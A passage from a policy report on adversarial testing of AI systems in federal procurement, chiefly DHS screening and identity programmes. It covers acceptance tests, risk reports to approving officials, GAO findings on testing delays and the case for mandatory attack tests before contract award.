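The agency should run an acceptance test on the delivered version, at the settings staff will use, before it makes the final payment. Even a good product will leave some risk, and several officials may have to decide whether to accept it. One accepts the risks of the AI use under M-25-21. Another signs the authorisation to operate, which covers the security of the information system. For DHS's largest purchases, a third approves each new stage of the programme. Under the department's April 2024 policy, that official was the Under Secretary for Management.

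To stop an attack from falling between their reviews, as the swapped gallery photograph could, they should all receive the same short report, and it should name the official who answers for the whole process. It needs to cover:

- the decision the officials have to make, and the date on which their approval will lapse
- the attacker, process and software version in the test
- the success rate and its plausible range, with the same figures for the current method
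- the attack paths that nobody tested, and the reasons
- the likely harm from a successful attack, and how the agency would notice and reverse it
- the remaining fixes, with their costs and dates
- any disagreement among the testers and reviewers.

A label such as "moderate risk" leaves out most of what an official needs. Suppose the report instead gives the number of impostors who got through each process: 8 of 100 for the new one (plausible range about 4 to 15 percent) and 12 of 100 for the old one (about 7 to 20 percent). The official can then see that the new process may stop more impostors, but that the test did not establish this.

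Officials may also feel pressure to approve a system. In its guidance on buying AI, the Department of the Interior (2026) tells acquisition teams to identify which actions amount to accepting a risk. This is sensible, because officials sometimes accept a risk without noticing, for instance by allowing a test to be delayed until after deployment. The department also tells teams to explore rewards, including bonuses, for "responsible risk acceptance tied to acceleration". An official who could earn a bonus by approving a system quickly has a reason to interpret a bad test result leniently. An agency could reduce this problem by rewarding well-reasoned refusals equally.

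### Narrowing the use, keeping the old method or not buying

Suppose officers using an old scanner miss 10 percent of prohibited items, whether or not a smuggler has disguised them. With a new detection model that decides which bags to search, the process misses 2 percent of undisguised items but 30 percent of disguised ones. The new process catches more items overall if fewer than about 29 percent of smugglers use the disguise. If the method becomes widely known, most smugglers may use it, and the new process could miss almost three times as many items as the old one.

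The agency could limit the model to adding alarms while officers continue to examine every image. If the model and the officers made their errors independently, both would miss 3 percent of disguised items. The real figure would probably be higher, because officers may look less carefully once they have a model to rely on. The agency would have to measure how many items the officers and the model miss together, and would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

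Keeping the old method is reasonable when it performs better under attack and can handle the workload, but it has drawbacks. DHS still uses the database that HART will replace. GAO found that relying on the old database poses continuing risks and that DHS has to spend more to keep it running. An agency that delays a purchase should therefore set a date for reconsidering, and check whether attackers can already get past the old system.

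The agency should not buy the system if attacks succeed too often, no affordable safeguard lowers the rate enough, and a narrower use would not meet the need. It should also reject the system if the vendor refuses the access needed to rule out a serious attack and the agency has no other way to limit the harm. A system could meet all of M-25-21's minimum practices and still fail an attack test, so the contract should include the agency's own limit on how often attacks may succeed.

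At renewal, the agency should compare the vendor's promises with its record, including how quickly it fixed weaknesses and whether it reported changes. The agency also needs to be able to end the contract. GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order when the government ends the contract for cause. On a $4 million order, the agency would have to cover any decommissioning costs above $1 million. Before it loses access to the system, the agency should collect the logs and a record of which model version handled which cases, since it may need them if an attack is discovered later.

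### How testing fits DHS programme schedules

As written, DHS's acquisition policy schedules testing at a sensible point. A programme first sets goals for cost, schedule and performance, and may then buy a limited number of units. It usually completes operational testing in realistic conditions to support the decision on full production, and it must assess cyber resilience before that decision. Programmes could test AI components against attacks during development, then use the first units to test operational processes.

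GAO reviewed 27 of the department's largest programmes, including ships and aircraft, but did not examine adversarial attacks on AI. As of September 2025, nine had met all their key performance goals and three had met some. GAO counted the other 15 as not having started testing, although at least two had done some early tests. Many were not yet due to finish testing, so the count does not mean they had neglected it.

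TSA reached its first target for new checkpoint scanners, 771 units, in September 2023, two years ahead of schedule. In August 2024, an independent tester finished evaluating a later addition that supports remote and cross-lane screening of bags. The tester found it effective but "not operationally resilient", and two scanner configurations no longer met the goal for cyber resilience. By August 2025, TSA had the authority to introduce the addition anyway. TSA said it was working with vendors on the problem and that the other configurations met all their goals. Going ahead may have been justified, but GAO does not report what conditions, if any, TSA attached.

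TSA officials said that new capabilities for the existing machines require only software upgrades. TSA can therefore improve detection without buying new hardware. But a single upgrade could change hundreds of machines at once, so each upgrade should trigger a retest.

Another programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, provides cybersecurity tools to civilian agencies. CISA needs those agencies' permission to run operational tests on their networks, and by September 2025 none had agreed. The programme had declared two capabilities operational in 2016 and 2019 but had not yet shown that it met any of its 16 performance goals. It still planned to seek approval for full deployment by August 2026, although it had no new date for the operational test. CBP could have a similar problem at departure gates, where airline staff run boarding. It should get the airlines to agree to covert tests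 before it expands a system that depends on their staff.

Developmental tests in 2023 suggested that HART met two of its four goals, but testing officials had not independently confirmed the results. After such a long delay, managers may be tempted to accept the unconfirmed results. DHS policy requires the test agent to be independent of the programme, the developer and the users, which offers some protection against this.

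Oversight also weakened during the period, and eight of the 27 programmes lost at least a fifth of their staff in a year. In October 2025, DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its major acquisitions. Three months later, officials did not know who would decide whether a programme had breached its cost and schedule goals. DHS had re-established at least part of the office by May 2026. Before testing begins, an assessor should therefore find out who can stop a purchase.

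### Should attack tests be mandatory before award?

OMB already directs agencies in M-25-22 to test proposed products where practicable, so it could make attack tests mandatory by adding a few words. The Federation of American Scientists argues for this requirement in defence. It wants vendors to take part in benchmarking (tests on shared tasks and measures) before the Pentagon awards a contract. Military staff would add their own red-teaming, because they know about classified threats and unusual conditions that an outside company is unlikely to reproduce. A shared store of results would let officials compare products and reuse earlier work.

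The argument also applies to homeland security. DHS's tests of remote identity products found large differences between the products, which a buyer could not have learned from a vendor's promise that its product was robust. A vendor also has more reason to cooperate while it is competing for the contract.

**Cost** is a serious objection to testing small purchases. The Federation says benchmarking advanced models can cost millions of dollars, and proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. That is little compared with the more than $55 billion DHS plans to invest in its major programmes, but no agency should spend $1 million testing a $200,000 licence. High entry costs could also drive away small companies, so the government should pay for the first test and charge vendors only for retests.

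The administration is worried about delays in adopting AI. In a White House (2025) announcement of the two memoranda, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed them on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Tests can add to the delays, especially if DHS has few people qualified to run them. But much of the delay in DHS programmes has other causes, such as design problems, funding and contract approvals. From June 2025, the secretary had to approve every contract obligation of $100,000 or more. CBS News' *DHS scraps Noem policy requiring secretary's review of all contracts above $100,000* reported that the department later dropped this rule. A two-week attack test of the finalists would add little time to a programme that lasts years, and could avoid a longer delay if it exposed a weakness before installation.

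Both vendors and agencies may want to keep some information secret. Vendors fear that testers will expose their designs, and the June draft of the GSA clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. Industry remained wary of the final version. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of it could still "hamper technology companies" from selling to the government (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Black-box tests and tests on the vendor's premises would address some of these concerns, although they find fewer weaknesses. The agency may not want to show a losing bidder exactly how its testers beat the product. It could disclose the score and the type of attack but keep the method secret.

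**Outdated results** are the hardest problem, particularly for language models. A procurement competition may last longer than a model stays on sale, so the winning vendor could deliver a version that testers never attacked. Testing before the contract is awarded therefore can't replace an acceptance test, but it can still eliminate the weakest products and show how a vendor responds when testers find a flaw. Results for a physical scanner should stay valid longer because its sensors change slowly.

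An agency would do better to require a short attack test of the finalist systems only when a successful attack could cause serious harm, whether or not it classes the use as high-impact. Requiring the test for every AI purchase would waste money on systems that no one has much reason to attack. After choosing a system, the agency would test the full process before deployment, and the contract would let it withhold payment if the system failed.
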